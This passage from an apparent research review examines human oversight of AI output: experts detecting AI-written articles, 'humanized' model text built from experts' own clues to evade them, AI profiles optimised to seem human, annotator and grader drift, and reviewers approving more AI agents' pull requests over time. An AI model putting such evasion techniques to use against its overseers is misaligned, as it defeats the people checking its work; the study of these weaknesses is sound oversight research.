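| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 (0) | 87 (10) | 93 (0) | 100 (10) | 93 (0) | 100 (0) |
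| o1-Pro | 97 (7) | 90 (10) | 17 (0) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 97 (0) |
| o1-Pro, humanized | 90 (23) | 87 (10) | 0 (3) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 100 (0) |

The majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles. Pangram, a commercial program, was the only automatic detector Russell and colleagues tried that did about as well.

### What the readers looked for

The inexperienced readers took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while heavy users looked for the particular words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the human articles contained more grammatical mistakes. They attributed neutral prose to AI as well, which led them to mislabel many human-written articles in a set drawn from newspapers and magazines.

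Russell and colleagues sorted the heavy users' 1,500 explanations by type of clue, with GPT-4o's help. Vocabulary came up in 53% of them. Sentence structure, such as lists of exactly three things or the pattern "not only … but also", came up in 36%. Grammar, originality and quotations each came up in 20% to 25%. One reader complained that every expert in an article spoke in the same voice as the article itself.

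Paraphrasing did very little to hide the signs of AI writing. Readers mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations of the paraphrased articles, up from 70% for the originals, probably because GPT-4o did the paraphrasing and added more of the words it tends to use.

The annotators relied on different cues. Only Annotator 1 noticed that the models reused certain names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Annotator 4 asked whether the details were specific and whether the piece had a purpose, and Annotator 5 focused on the quotations. Annotator 2 relied most on vocabulary and had never used Claude. In round two, this annotator missed a fifth of Claude's articles and flagged nearly a third of the human ones as AI. Three others who were also new to Claude caught at least 97% of its articles, so knowing one model's prose can be enough to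 recognise another's, provided the reader knows more than its typical vocabulary. Vocabulary came up in 31% of the explanations for mistaking human articles for AI, typically because the journalist had used a word like "delve".

### Annotator 3

Annotator 3, a British copyeditor who used ChatGPT every day, caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles, 17% of the o1-Pro articles and none of the humanized ones. In the last round, they flagged only one of 60 articles as AI-written, and a person had written it.

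Annotator 3's written explanations show that they went wrong by treating informal language as a sign of a human author. They never mentioned formality in rounds two and three. After o1-Pro began to use contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", they mentioned it in 67% of their explanations in round four and 83% in round five. This was a loss of sensitivity, because Annotator 3 was counting a feature of the machine's prose as evidence of a human author. The catch rate alone could not distinguish this from a higher threshold for calling an article AI-written, because their false-alarm rate was already zero and could not fall.

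The belief had been reasonable, because GPT-4o's articles were stiff unless someone asked for something else, so an informal article probably did come from a person. With the new model, informality was no longer a reliable sign of a human author, but Annotator 3 got no feedback and couldn't find this out. By the start of round five they had judged 240 articles, and they relied on the mistaken clue more than before. The other readers sensed that the task had changed. Average confidence fell from 4.48 in round three to 4.21 in round four, and in round five the readers gave 15% of their verdicts the lowest possible confidence.

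By the last round, Annotator 1 had grown so suspicious that they flagged 23% of the human articles, but the majority vote was still perfect because the other four readers were looking at different things. If the five readers' errors in that round had been independent, their individual rates imply that a majority would catch about 97% of the humanized articles and wrongly flag fewer than one human article in a thousand. Voting had made the results worse for the students who sorted images of blood cells, but four of these five readers were usually right.

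The result depends on the annotators making independent errors. Five copies of Annotator 3 would have judged all 30 humanized articles to be human-written. The vote's single mistake, on an o1-Pro article, happened in much the same way, because the three readers who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure all found too little evidence in either to call it AI-written. An employer who wants a panel to stay accurate when the model changes should therefore choose people who give different reasons for their verdicts, and their accuracy on the current model won't show whether they do.

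### Whether using chatbots created the skill

Russell and colleagues chose their heavy users partly because they were good at the task. Of the five readers they began with, one did very well, and that reader was a freelance editor who worked on AI-generated text every day. They then tested ten similar candidates, who had all edited AI text, used language models often and worked as writers or editors. Each candidate judged five articles, each of which at most two of the original readers had got right, and needed four correct answers to continue. The five who passed judged the rest of the first round, and four of them reached its pass mark of 54 out of 60. Annotator 3's rates in that round correspond to a score of exactly 54.

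The 92.7% figure doesn't represent typical heavy users, because six of the ten experienced candidates never qualified. Some of those six may still have been good, since a reader who is right about 80% of such articles will fail a five-article test roughly one time in four. Those who did qualify caught about 94% on new articles in rounds two and three, so their skill wasn't just first-round luck. But nobody had tested them before they started using chatbots or tracked them as they used them, so the skill may have preceded their chatbot use. For example, editors who quickly notice the patterns in AI writing may be given more of it to clean up.

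The division between heavy users and inexperienced readers does not exactly match how often they used chatbots. Three of the five heavy users worked with chatbots weekly, not daily, while one of the four inexperienced readers used them every day in a finance and operations job. The inexperienced group did little better than guessing, even though its other three members wrote, edited or taught English for a living. The successful readers all used chatbots for writing. This pattern is suggestive, but it rests on nine people, four of whom had to pass a test to be included.

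A larger group of experienced readers did almost as well on average. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 native speakers who worked on or with language models judged about 9,000 examples in nine languages, with an average accuracy of 87.6%. They mostly chose between a human text and a machine text shown side by side, which is easier than judging one alone, and for some sets they saw labelled examples beforehand. Even so, accuracy ranged from 100% on Russian news to 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% on Arabic tweets. The Arabic annotator recognised only 15% of GPT-4o's tweets in the Levantine dialect. Wang and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human detection and recruited no inexperienced readers, so their study can't show how much of the accuracy came from experience.

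The Czech experiment also counts against a simple effect of exposure. Milička and colleagues asked people how often they used language models, on an eight-point scale from never to every day. Among readers without feedback, each step up the scale changed the log-odds of a right answer by 0.017, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.105 to 0.139. If the steps add up evenly, that interval allows a gap of about 20 percentage points in either direction between people who never use the models and people who use them every day. The result is therefore compatible with a moderate benefit from daily use, but it rules out anything like the gap of about 42 points in accuracy between Russell's two groups, at least for short Czech passages and when any kind of use counts.

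The other study, *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024), comes from Temple University in Philadelphia. The researchers had thought that time online might either train people to recognise AI text or make it seem normal. They showed young American adults 96 short news items of the kind that circulate on social media, half of them written by ChatGPT 3.5. The 187 people who gave usable judgements were right 57% of the time. The researchers also scored how much time people spent on their phones and social media, how often they shared things and how often they checked their phones. Heavier users were more likely to mistake AI text for human text (p = .014).

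Temple University's news article about the study says heavier use "typically led to" such mistakes, which is stronger than the evidence supports. The analysis was exploratory, and the link between phone habits and overall sensitivity was not significant (p = .083). Heavy users may simply have had a lower threshold for calling any text human. The questionnaire also did not cover how much AI writing participants had read. Chein and colleagues picked their human texts mostly from 2011 to 2014 to be sure no machine had written them, but nobody knows what share of the text in participants' own feeds was machine-written.

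The same laboratory later saw a similar pattern in children. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, tested 37 children aged six to ten on short texts and pictures. The children were right 49% of the time, and those who used more technology at home did worse (correlation −0.52, confidence interval −0.73 to −0.24). The technology score included televisions, voice assistants and robot vacuum cleaners, and every parent said their child had not used generative AI. Langer and colleagues suggest that frequent users may have grown accustomed to AI content. They also suggest an alternative, similar to Annotator 3's problem: children who often see polished output from new models may expect AI to look polished, but the study's texts and pictures came from older models with less polished output.

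The Temple sample also gives a reason to suspect that the freelancers had some of their skill before they used chatbots. Scores on a short test of abstract reasoning strongly predicted who could tell AI text from human text. The best tenth of participants had a d′ above 1 on texts of about 50 words, though nobody had recruited them for their experience with AI. Russell and colleagues' screening would tend to select people like these, whatever they did for a living.

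### Editing and scrolling

The findings need not conflict if the kind of exposure matters more than the amount. Someone who edits a chatbot's draft knows that a machine wrote it and has to find what is wrong with each sentence in order to fix it. Repeatedly deleting phrases such as "a testament to" is close to the lessons with explained examples that helped Clark and colleagues' crowd workers. So although Russell and colleagues gave their heavy users no feedback, those users may well have already had years of it. A person scrolling through social media sees AI text without a label, mixed in with other posts, and has no reason to examine it.

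This would explain why the daily chatbot user in finance did no better than the rest of the inexperienced group, and why using chatbots on a phone might make people worse at detection while editing makes them better. It is still a guess, because the Czech question did not separate people who wrote with chatbots from people who used them for other things, such as finding recipes. Many of those volunteers were students, and if many of them used chatbots for essays, the lack of any visible benefit would count against the idea. A better test would randomly assign people to spend a month either editing a model's drafts or only reading the same drafts unlabelled, and then give both groups texts from that model and from a newer one.

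If the explanation is right, it also limits how far the freelancers' success applies to other overseers. A person who grades chatbot answers always knows that a machine wrote them, but is seldom told whether they are correct.

### Mistakes that readers share

Four colleagues outvoted Annotator 3's individual error, but most readers make the same mistakes as each other. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022; journal version 2023) asked 4,600 people across six experiments to judge 7,600 self-descriptions from job, dating and Airbnb profiles. Accuracy in the three main experiments was between 50% and 52%. It was 51.6% when participants were paid for right answers and 51.2% when they received immediate feedback.

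These readers agreed with each other slightly but reliably more than they would have by guessing at random (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their verdicts were almost unrelated to whether AI had written the text, so the agreement had to come from shared beliefs about how machines write. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made readers suspect AI with the features that actually marked AI text.

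| Feature of the profile | What readers inferred | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive content | AI | More common in AI text |
| Grammatical errors | AI | More common in human text |
| Long words or rare word pairs | AI | More common in human text |
| First-person speech, family topics | Human | No reliable difference |

The profiles contained visible clues to whether AI had written them. A separate group of crowd workers marked profiles as nonsensical or repetitive without having to guess who wrote them. A rule that called a profile AI-written when at least a third of its raters had marked it this way was right 58.8% of the time. Readers who were asked directly about authorship were right 51.7% of the time, because they also relied on misleading clues that cancelled out the useful ones.

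That study used GPT-3-generation models, but Russell's four inexperienced readers held two of the same mistaken beliefs, about unusual words and about grammar, in the GPT-4o era. Two years of living with ChatGPT had evidently not corrected these beliefs, though four people are a small sample.

Shared mistakes are also predictable. Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether readers would judge a profile to be human. The classifiers were right only about 58% of the time, but the researchers could still use them to produce AI profiles optimised to seem human. New readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary AI profiles and 51.7% of profiles by real people. For job applications, they judged 71% of the optimised texts to be human. Taking a vote doesn't correct such mistakes, because adding readers who share the same false belief makes the wrong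 answer more likely to win.

In Russell and colleagues' last round, humanization was an attack of the same kind, aimed at experts and based on clues the experts had supplied. It worked only against Annotator 3. The experts' lists of clues were evidently incomplete, or o1-Pro could not follow them fully. For instance, the model used fewer overused words and replaced invented names with those of real people, but it gave those people titles such as "Dr." far more often than journalists do, and the experts noticed.

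### Readers and models in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with experienced chatbot users and the models of late 2026. Most recent studies of readers use older models or test other kinds of expert. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which included text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, participants recognised 58.6% of fabricated AI news as machine-made but only 44.6% of truthful AI news. They may have taken dubious claims as a sign of AI writing, which would be another surface cue.

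Knowing the subject doesn't help much in recognising AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, covers a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. In another, 45 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI answers to newspaper readers' mental-health questions from answers by experts. These people had long experience of judging student prose or giving advice, which is different from experience of how chatbots write.

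Outside experiments, it is hard to know whether readers who suspect AI writing are right. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* analyses 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books, collected in early 2026. Among reviews of books about generative AI, 35% (13 of 37) said they suspected that AI had written the book, compared with 5.7% for gardening, the next highest category. Readers of books about AI probably know chatbots well and may have recognised the style. But a book about AI also prompts readers to wonder whether AI wrote it, and that category has the most self-published titles. Some reviewers cited solid evidence, such as an author who did not exist, while others used "AI-generated" to mean shallow.

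Automatic detectors have improved a great deal. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the guidebook of expert clues, it caught at best 78% of the AI articles and almost none of the humanized ones. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on some 36,000 documents with a short prompt and no guidebook. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same as the latest version of Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well and costs roughly three cents per document, whereas Russell and colleagues paid about $14 per article for the verdicts of five freelancers. There is now little reason to hire such a panel just to determine whether a person or an AI wrote a text, though these detectors could give human readers the feedback that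 Annotator 3 lacked.

A reader who still wants to learn the skill has to choose which clues to learn. Desai and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Each company's models therefore still have their own writing habits, and a reader who has learned one company's vocabulary could do badly on another's texts, as Annotator 2 did with Claude. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of 61,608 short stories, points to clues that may last longer. New model versions often lose their surface habits, but AI stories also tend to spell out their themes, tie up every cause and effect and follow strictly chronological order. Using only such features of plot and structure, a classifier separated AI stories from human ones with a score of 93% (macro-F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms). Annotators 4 and 5, who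 looked beyond vocabulary to an article's purpose and quotations, were the only two who never mistook a human article for AI writing in either o1-Pro round. Each still caught at least 93% of the AI articles.

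## Annotators and graders who label for weeks

Paid annotators often label qualities that careful people disagree about, such as tone, helpfulness or manipulation. They also work far longer than participants in most detection experiments. A few projects kept records detailed enough to show how annotators change over days or weeks. Several of these had people label tweets, photographs or school essays, so they apply to AI oversight only by analogy.

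### Four weeks with AI-generated dialogues

The study closest to an AI overseer's work is *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), in which 25 people labeled 1,021 AI-generated dialogues where someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were experts (psychologists or communication specialists), and the other fifteen were teachers, parents and adolescents. For each dialogue, annotators chose from a list of 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, and described the influencer's intentions, the target's reaction and the likely consequences in their own words.

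Every annotator labelled 30 dialogues in the first week and about 174 new ones over the next two weeks. The first 30 served as anchor items, which the annotators labelled again from scratch in the fourth week.

The table gives the average number of items per dialogue and the agreement between annotators on techniques. Markiewicz and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They gave partial credit for lists that overlapped.

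| | Experts, week 1 | Experts, week 4 | Others, week 1 | Others, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 2.06 | 2.29 | 2.68 | 2.51 |
| Reactions | 1.40 | 1.83 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Intentions | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| Consequences | 2.28 | 3.27 | 2.45 | 2.51 |
| Agreement (alpha) | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.290 | 0.286 |

Answers in all groups tended to become more detailed the second time. The experts' answers changed most, and the other annotators mostly did not write more. Annotators also became more cautious, describing consequences as possible where they had earlier described them as certain. Agreement among the experts rose by about 0.02, but that figure is based on ten people. Across all 25 annotators, alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327, a change that chance could easily produce.

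The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but annotators changed many individual labels. On average, they kept only 65% of their first labels for a given technique, with about 75% kept for "flattery" and 41% for "liking". The most common swap was from "liking" to "labeling", and by the fourth week "labeling" had become 46% more common. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that people had moved from broad, intuitive categories to more specific ones. That is plausible, although even the most common swap occurred only 15 times.

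Average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes. This was probably partly because annotators had read the same dialogues three weeks earlier, but they also sped up on new dialogues during the middle two weeks. The calculation excluded gaps of less than a minute between submissions, so it can't show whether anyone had started to skip texts.

People became more confident in their labels (from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale) and rated their own competence higher. Their score on a standard workload questionnaire also rose, from about 51 to 61, as they reported more effort and frustration and rated their performance lower. Markiewicz and colleagues read this as a stage of learning in which people begin to notice their own mistakes, but fatigue from four weeks of work could produce the same ratings.

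The study had no comparison group, and all the annotators could ask the organisers questions in a calibration session after the first round. The session did not cover particular dialogues, but it may still have caused some of the changes that the study attributes to practice.

### Models trained on the early and late labels

Markiewicz and colleagues also tested whether the late labels were more useful for training AI. They showed the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled dialogues from either the first or the fourth week, then asked it to label dialogues from the two weeks in between. They calculated the score by dividing the number of techniques listed by both the model and the annotators by the number listed by either.

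| Labelled examples shown | Week 1 labels | Week 4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| 30 | 0.521 | 0.536 |

Without any examples, the model scored 0.383. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on the labels, scored 0.268 with the early set and 0.275 with the late set. All these scores are based on techniques that at least three of the five annotators had chosen for a dialogue. When agreement between two annotators was enough, the scores were much lower, and the early and late labels produced about equal scores.

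The late labels were therefore slightly better at predicting the middle ones, which served as the answer key. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds, because the same annotators wrote the answer key after the calibration session. If they had all settled on a mistaken reading of "liking" in the second week and kept it, the late labels would share that mistake with the answer key and the early labels would not, so the late labels would still predict it better. Testing against labels from experts outside the project would avoid this problem.

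### Why agreement and confidence are not accuracy

Intra-annotator agreement measures how consistently one person labels the same item on two occasions. It seems a natural way to check a judge when there is no answer key. In the dialogue study, it averaged 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for the others, again on the alpha scale.

Imagine a yes-or-no task that does have right answers. A judge is right with probability p on the first occasion and q on the second, and the errors are independent. The chance that the two answers match is

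pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A judge whose accuracy rises from 70% to 90% matches their earlier answer 66% of the time. So does a judge whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, because the order doesn't affect the calculation. A judge who stays at 90% matches 82% of the time, as does one who stays at 10%. Low self-agreement means that a judge is inconsistent or has changed, but it doesn't show whether the change was for the better. Markiewicz and colleagues point out that perfect self-agreement would rule out any improvement.

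In practice, errors are seldom independent, because a feature that misleads someone once will probably mislead them again. It may also mislead other people, which is how readers in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments came to agree on false signs of AI writing. One annotator in the dialogue study said that repeated brand names made some dialogues easier to classify. If all the annotators learned that cue, they would work faster, feel more confident and agree more often, whether or not the cue was reliable.

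People who know a task very well may still disagree with their own earlier labels. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert had invented the scheme, and repeated the work twice, five weeks to ten months apart. Kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. In two of the myths, the expert often used the same function one step earlier or later than before. Either reading of an ancient myth may be reasonable, so low agreement on labels does not necessarily mean the expert worked carelessly. The study had only one expert, so it is weak evidence of how consistent most experts are.

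### Ten weeks with tweets

Agreement fell steeply in a longer project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students trained on 65 tweets, then labeled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means a pair of students gave the same label to about 94% of the tweets at first and 68% at the end.

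The tweets had not obviously become harder to label. Agreement barely depended on a tweet's length or on a program's confidence that it was in Setswana. Most disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that the students had begun to label without paying close attention. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in the training round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with the clearest increase in two of the three students. But the length of runs also depends on how common each label is. If labels with shares p₁, p₂ and so on come up in random order, the average run is 1/(1 − Σp²) labels long. The shares in the finished dataset give an average of about 1.6. A student who called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average about 1.85 even while reading every tweet. The longer runs may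 therefore come from inattention or from a growing readiness to label tweets neutral.

The students' labelling speed did not explain why their agreement fell. The typical time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds to under nine, but the largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high. The students also spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed on than on the others.

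The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets where more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues think people working at the same time have similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. They also note that some of the later batches coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. By the seventh batch, the average gap between the first and last student's labels had grown to more than 20 days.

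Alternatively, the students may have been sitting together and discussing the tweets, since three of them reached the same tweet within a minute of each other hundreds of times. They could not see each other's labels, but they could still have talked. If they did, agreement in March was artificially high, and part of the later fall only reflects their working apart. Either way, the fall doesn't establish that any one student became less accurate.

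### Accuracy within one sitting

Accuracy is easier to track when workers label photographs, because each photograph has a known answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined the records of CIFAR-10H, a project in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. On average, the workers sorted 94.9% of their photographs correctly.

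Only 18 of them lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between their first 100 photographs and their second 100. Half of the 18 passed the project's attention checks. A worker who was steadily right 95% of the time would show such a drop by chance less than once in a thousand sessions, so most of the 18 probably did change. Harder pictures were not the cause, because other workers remained accurate on the same photographs.

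Individual annotators' accuracy changed in very different ways. Annotator 54 improved over the first photographs, was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. Annotator 1004 fell to about 15% for a short stretch after the hundredth photograph and then returned to normal. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for 120 photographs before a sharp decline. Mou and colleagues picked these three because their accuracy changed so distinctly, so they show what can happen within 200 photographs rather than what usually happens. Nearly everyone else avoided a large decline. But sorting a photograph takes little effort, and people who check long answers may tire sooner.

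### Criteria that people discover by grading

Some changes in judgement are not caused by tiredness. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models as they graded a model's outputs. Most of them judged how well the model had picked out the names in 100 tweets. The participants chose their criteria with the help of a tool called EvalGen and marked outputs as good or bad. The tool then looked for automatic checks that matched their grades.

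The participants worked out the criteria they needed for grading while they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they had not thought of, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Another participant, who was not among the five, still had to stop and think about whether the model could list "Nike" if a tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

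This kind of change is partly learning. Nobody can write complete instructions for outputs they have never seen, and noticing a new type of fault makes someone a better grader. But one of the study's examples is harder to classify. Two participants began with the rule that every item the model extracted had to be a proper noun. After seeing outputs that often broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. They may have realised that the original rule was stricter than they needed, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because Shankar and colleagues did not test whether the later criteria led to better results and the sessions lasted only about an hour.

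One participant twice gave an output a bad grade they no longer thought it deserved, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. This would raise intra-annotator agreement but make the grades a less accurate record of what the participant wanted. Rewarding consistency may encourage this behavior. It would be better to let graders settle their criteria on a first set of outputs and then regrade that set. One participant recommended looking at 20 or more examples before choosing any criteria.

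### What exam boards know about essay graders

Exam boards have worried for decades about graders' standards changing, since a pupil's mark should not depend on the day someone reads the essay. In *Problems in stabilizing the judgment process*, Quellmalz (1980) distinguished between a grader's gradual drift from the agreed criteria within one session and the use of different standards in different sessions.

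Much of the later research measured severity, meaning how low a grader's marks are for work of a given quality. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews this research. In Congdon and McQueen's 2000 study, 16 trained graders marked the work of 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days, and individual graders' severity changed significantly from day to day. McKinley and Boulet followed examiners of clinical skills for three months and found that some who had seemed stable drifted too. Harik and colleagues tried to correct marks using earlier estimates of each examiner's severity. The corrections worked for a month or two, but after five or six months they were useless or made the marks worse.

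A statistically significant change in grading can still be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics scoring in a large school testing programme was fairly stable from one round of tests to another. Graders of short English answers became slightly stricter, while essay graders became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a pupil's final score was less than one point, on scales between 432 and 582 points wide. Averages can hide changes that cancel out, but these suggest that an organised scoring programme can keep drift small.

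Park's analysis separates severity from discrimination, which is how well a grader tells essays of different quality apart. Severity corresponds closely to threshold, and discrimination to sensitivity. Park studied 32 graders who scored essays for a teaching certificate over at least six rounds of the test, and most of them kept their severity steady. Park then simulated ten graders and changed their behaviour between two rounds. Changing their severity hardly affected how many essays ended up in the right category, but changing their discrimination had a larger effect.

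The simulation is reassuring about severity only if someone corrects for it. Park's statistical model could do so because it estimated every grader's severity afresh in each round. If an AI company simply averaged its annotators' ratings, a shift in their severity would remain in the data uncorrected.

Feedback has been less useful to essay graders than it was to the Czech readers of AI text. Park describes two studies, by Wilson and Case and by Hoskens and Wilson, in which graders continued to drift even though they or their team leaders received regular estimates of severity. The reason may be that the Czech readers learned which of two particular texts they had misjudged, while a grader who hears only that their marks are low still has to guess which essays deserved more.

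### How to tell learning, fatigue and shifting standards apart

Learning, fatigue and a shift in standards can all make an annotator disagree with their earlier labels, but they should leave different traces.

| Cause | Items with known answers | After a short rest | Items labelled before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Sensitivity rises | The gain remains | New labels fit the written definitions better |
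| Fatigue | Sensitivity falls | Sensitivity recovers | Labels mostly change at random |
| Shifting standard | Threshold moves, sensitivity stays the same | The shift remains | Labels mostly change in one direction |

Known answers are the most informative of these, and exam boards can supply them even for essays. In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) had a panel of very experienced graders agree on scores for a set of benchmark essays, then distributed copies during the real marking so they could check separately for changes in severity, accuracy and the use of particular scores. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, by Donoghue and Sgammato, describes a method that takes less work, called trend scoring, in which graders mark a sample of old answers again in a later round. Without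 agreed scores, this shows whether standards have changed but not which standard was better. RLHF projects can check their labellers for drift in the same ways.

Rest helps to identify fatigue, but a short break is a better test than a long one. Mou and colleagues cite an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The trainees' drafts differed more from the versions that senior staff approved as each working day went on, with a partial recovery around midday that was weaker towards the end of the week. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found that people who score essays for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, were less accurate in live scoring when more days had passed since their last session. These scorers had presumably rested, but may have lost touch with the standard.

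Standards can also shift because the mix of items changes, as happened to the people who searched images for rare targets. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers judged whether uses of "rather than" in scientific papers were annoying. They objected to about one in ten uses from 2026 and almost none from 2019. Their second batch came mostly from 2026, so the team included some uses from 2019 to keep the annotators' standards from shifting.

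People contradict themselves even when nothing about them has changed, so a project that repeats items needs a baseline. It could hide some repeats within the same day and others several weeks apart. Suppose an annotator matches their own labels 85% of the time on the same day and 65% of the time after three weeks. The same-day mismatches reflect ordinary inconsistency, and only the further 20-point drop needs another explanation. If the later labels moved mostly in one direction, as some did from "liking" to "labeling" in the dialogue study, the most likely cause is a change in standards. To check whether the new standard is better, the project could show both sets of labels to outside experts, without dates, and ask which fits the written definitions better. A tired annotator may also fall back on one convenient label, which would look like a change in standards, so some of the long-gap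 repeats should come at the start of a shift.

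## Programmers reviewing code written by AI agents

A pull request is a proposal to change a software project's code, submitted with a description of the change. In a code review, another programmer reads the proposal and approves it, asks for changes or only leaves comments.

AI agents now open many pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub records who reviewed each one, when, and with what verdict. These records cover months of real work, but nobody knows how many of the approved changes were faulty. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents had opened by 1 August 2025. It includes the reviews and comments for 33,596 of them, from the more popular projects.

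### More approvals and fewer comments

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used this collection to test whether reviewers approve more of the agents' code as they see more of it. It covered the 400 people who had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times, with 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025, and split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier halves to 36.8% in the later ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

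They also divided each reviewer's history into tenths and pooled the results. The comment-only row is the remainder after the two verdicts.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. Most reviews contained no verdict, so the low approval rate doesn't mean that reviewers rejected most code changes. Among reviews with a verdict, the share asking for revisions fell from 29% to 12%.

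A pull request can also go through several reviews. If a reviewer approves it after two rounds of comments, it adds three reviews to the total but only one approval, while an immediate approval adds one of each. Part of the rise may therefore have occurred because the agents' changes needed fewer rounds.

The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier halves to 13.5 hours in the later ones. This time includes how long a pull request waited, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

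About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. These percentages are weak evidence about individuals, because the median reviewer made only 17 reviews. Even if a reviewer had a constant one-in-three chance of approving, the difference in approval rate between the first and second halves of their reviews would have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, close to the observed 25. The average shift across 400 people is reliable, but we can't tell from the data which reviewers changed.

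### What the controls rule out

Yu and colleagues first tried to separate the effects of experience and calendar date. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the number of earlier reviews and the date. The average coefficient was +0.11 for experience and −0.007 for date, and the experience coefficient was positive for 65% of reviewers. This is weak evidence against a trend that affected all reviewers at the same time. The paper gives no units for the coefficients, so their sizes can't be compared, and experience and date both increase with every review, so their effects are hard to separate.

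Code may also improve with the reviewer's own experience. GitHub (2025) said when it launched Copilot's coding agent that the agent would tag whoever assigned a task to review the result, so reviewers of Copilot's code have often written its instructions too. By their thirtieth task, they may describe the work more clearly or have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. They would then approve more of the code as they gained experience, regardless of the date, because the code was better.

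The size of the code changes stayed about the same over the seven months, which rules out the explanation that agents were submitting smaller and smaller ones. But size doesn't show whether a change contains a serious bug.

The next control used 108 people who had reviewed more than one agent. Among those with at least five reviews of a given agent, approval rose by 9.8 points for Copilot, 9.4 for OpenAI's Codex and 8.7 for Devin. It fell by 10.3 points for Cursor, but that figure comes from only ten reviewers. The similar rises for three agents make it less likely that improvements to a single product explain the trend. However, almost nobody had reviewed two agents often enough for a direct comparison, and the developers of all four agents updated them during 2025, so they may all have improved.

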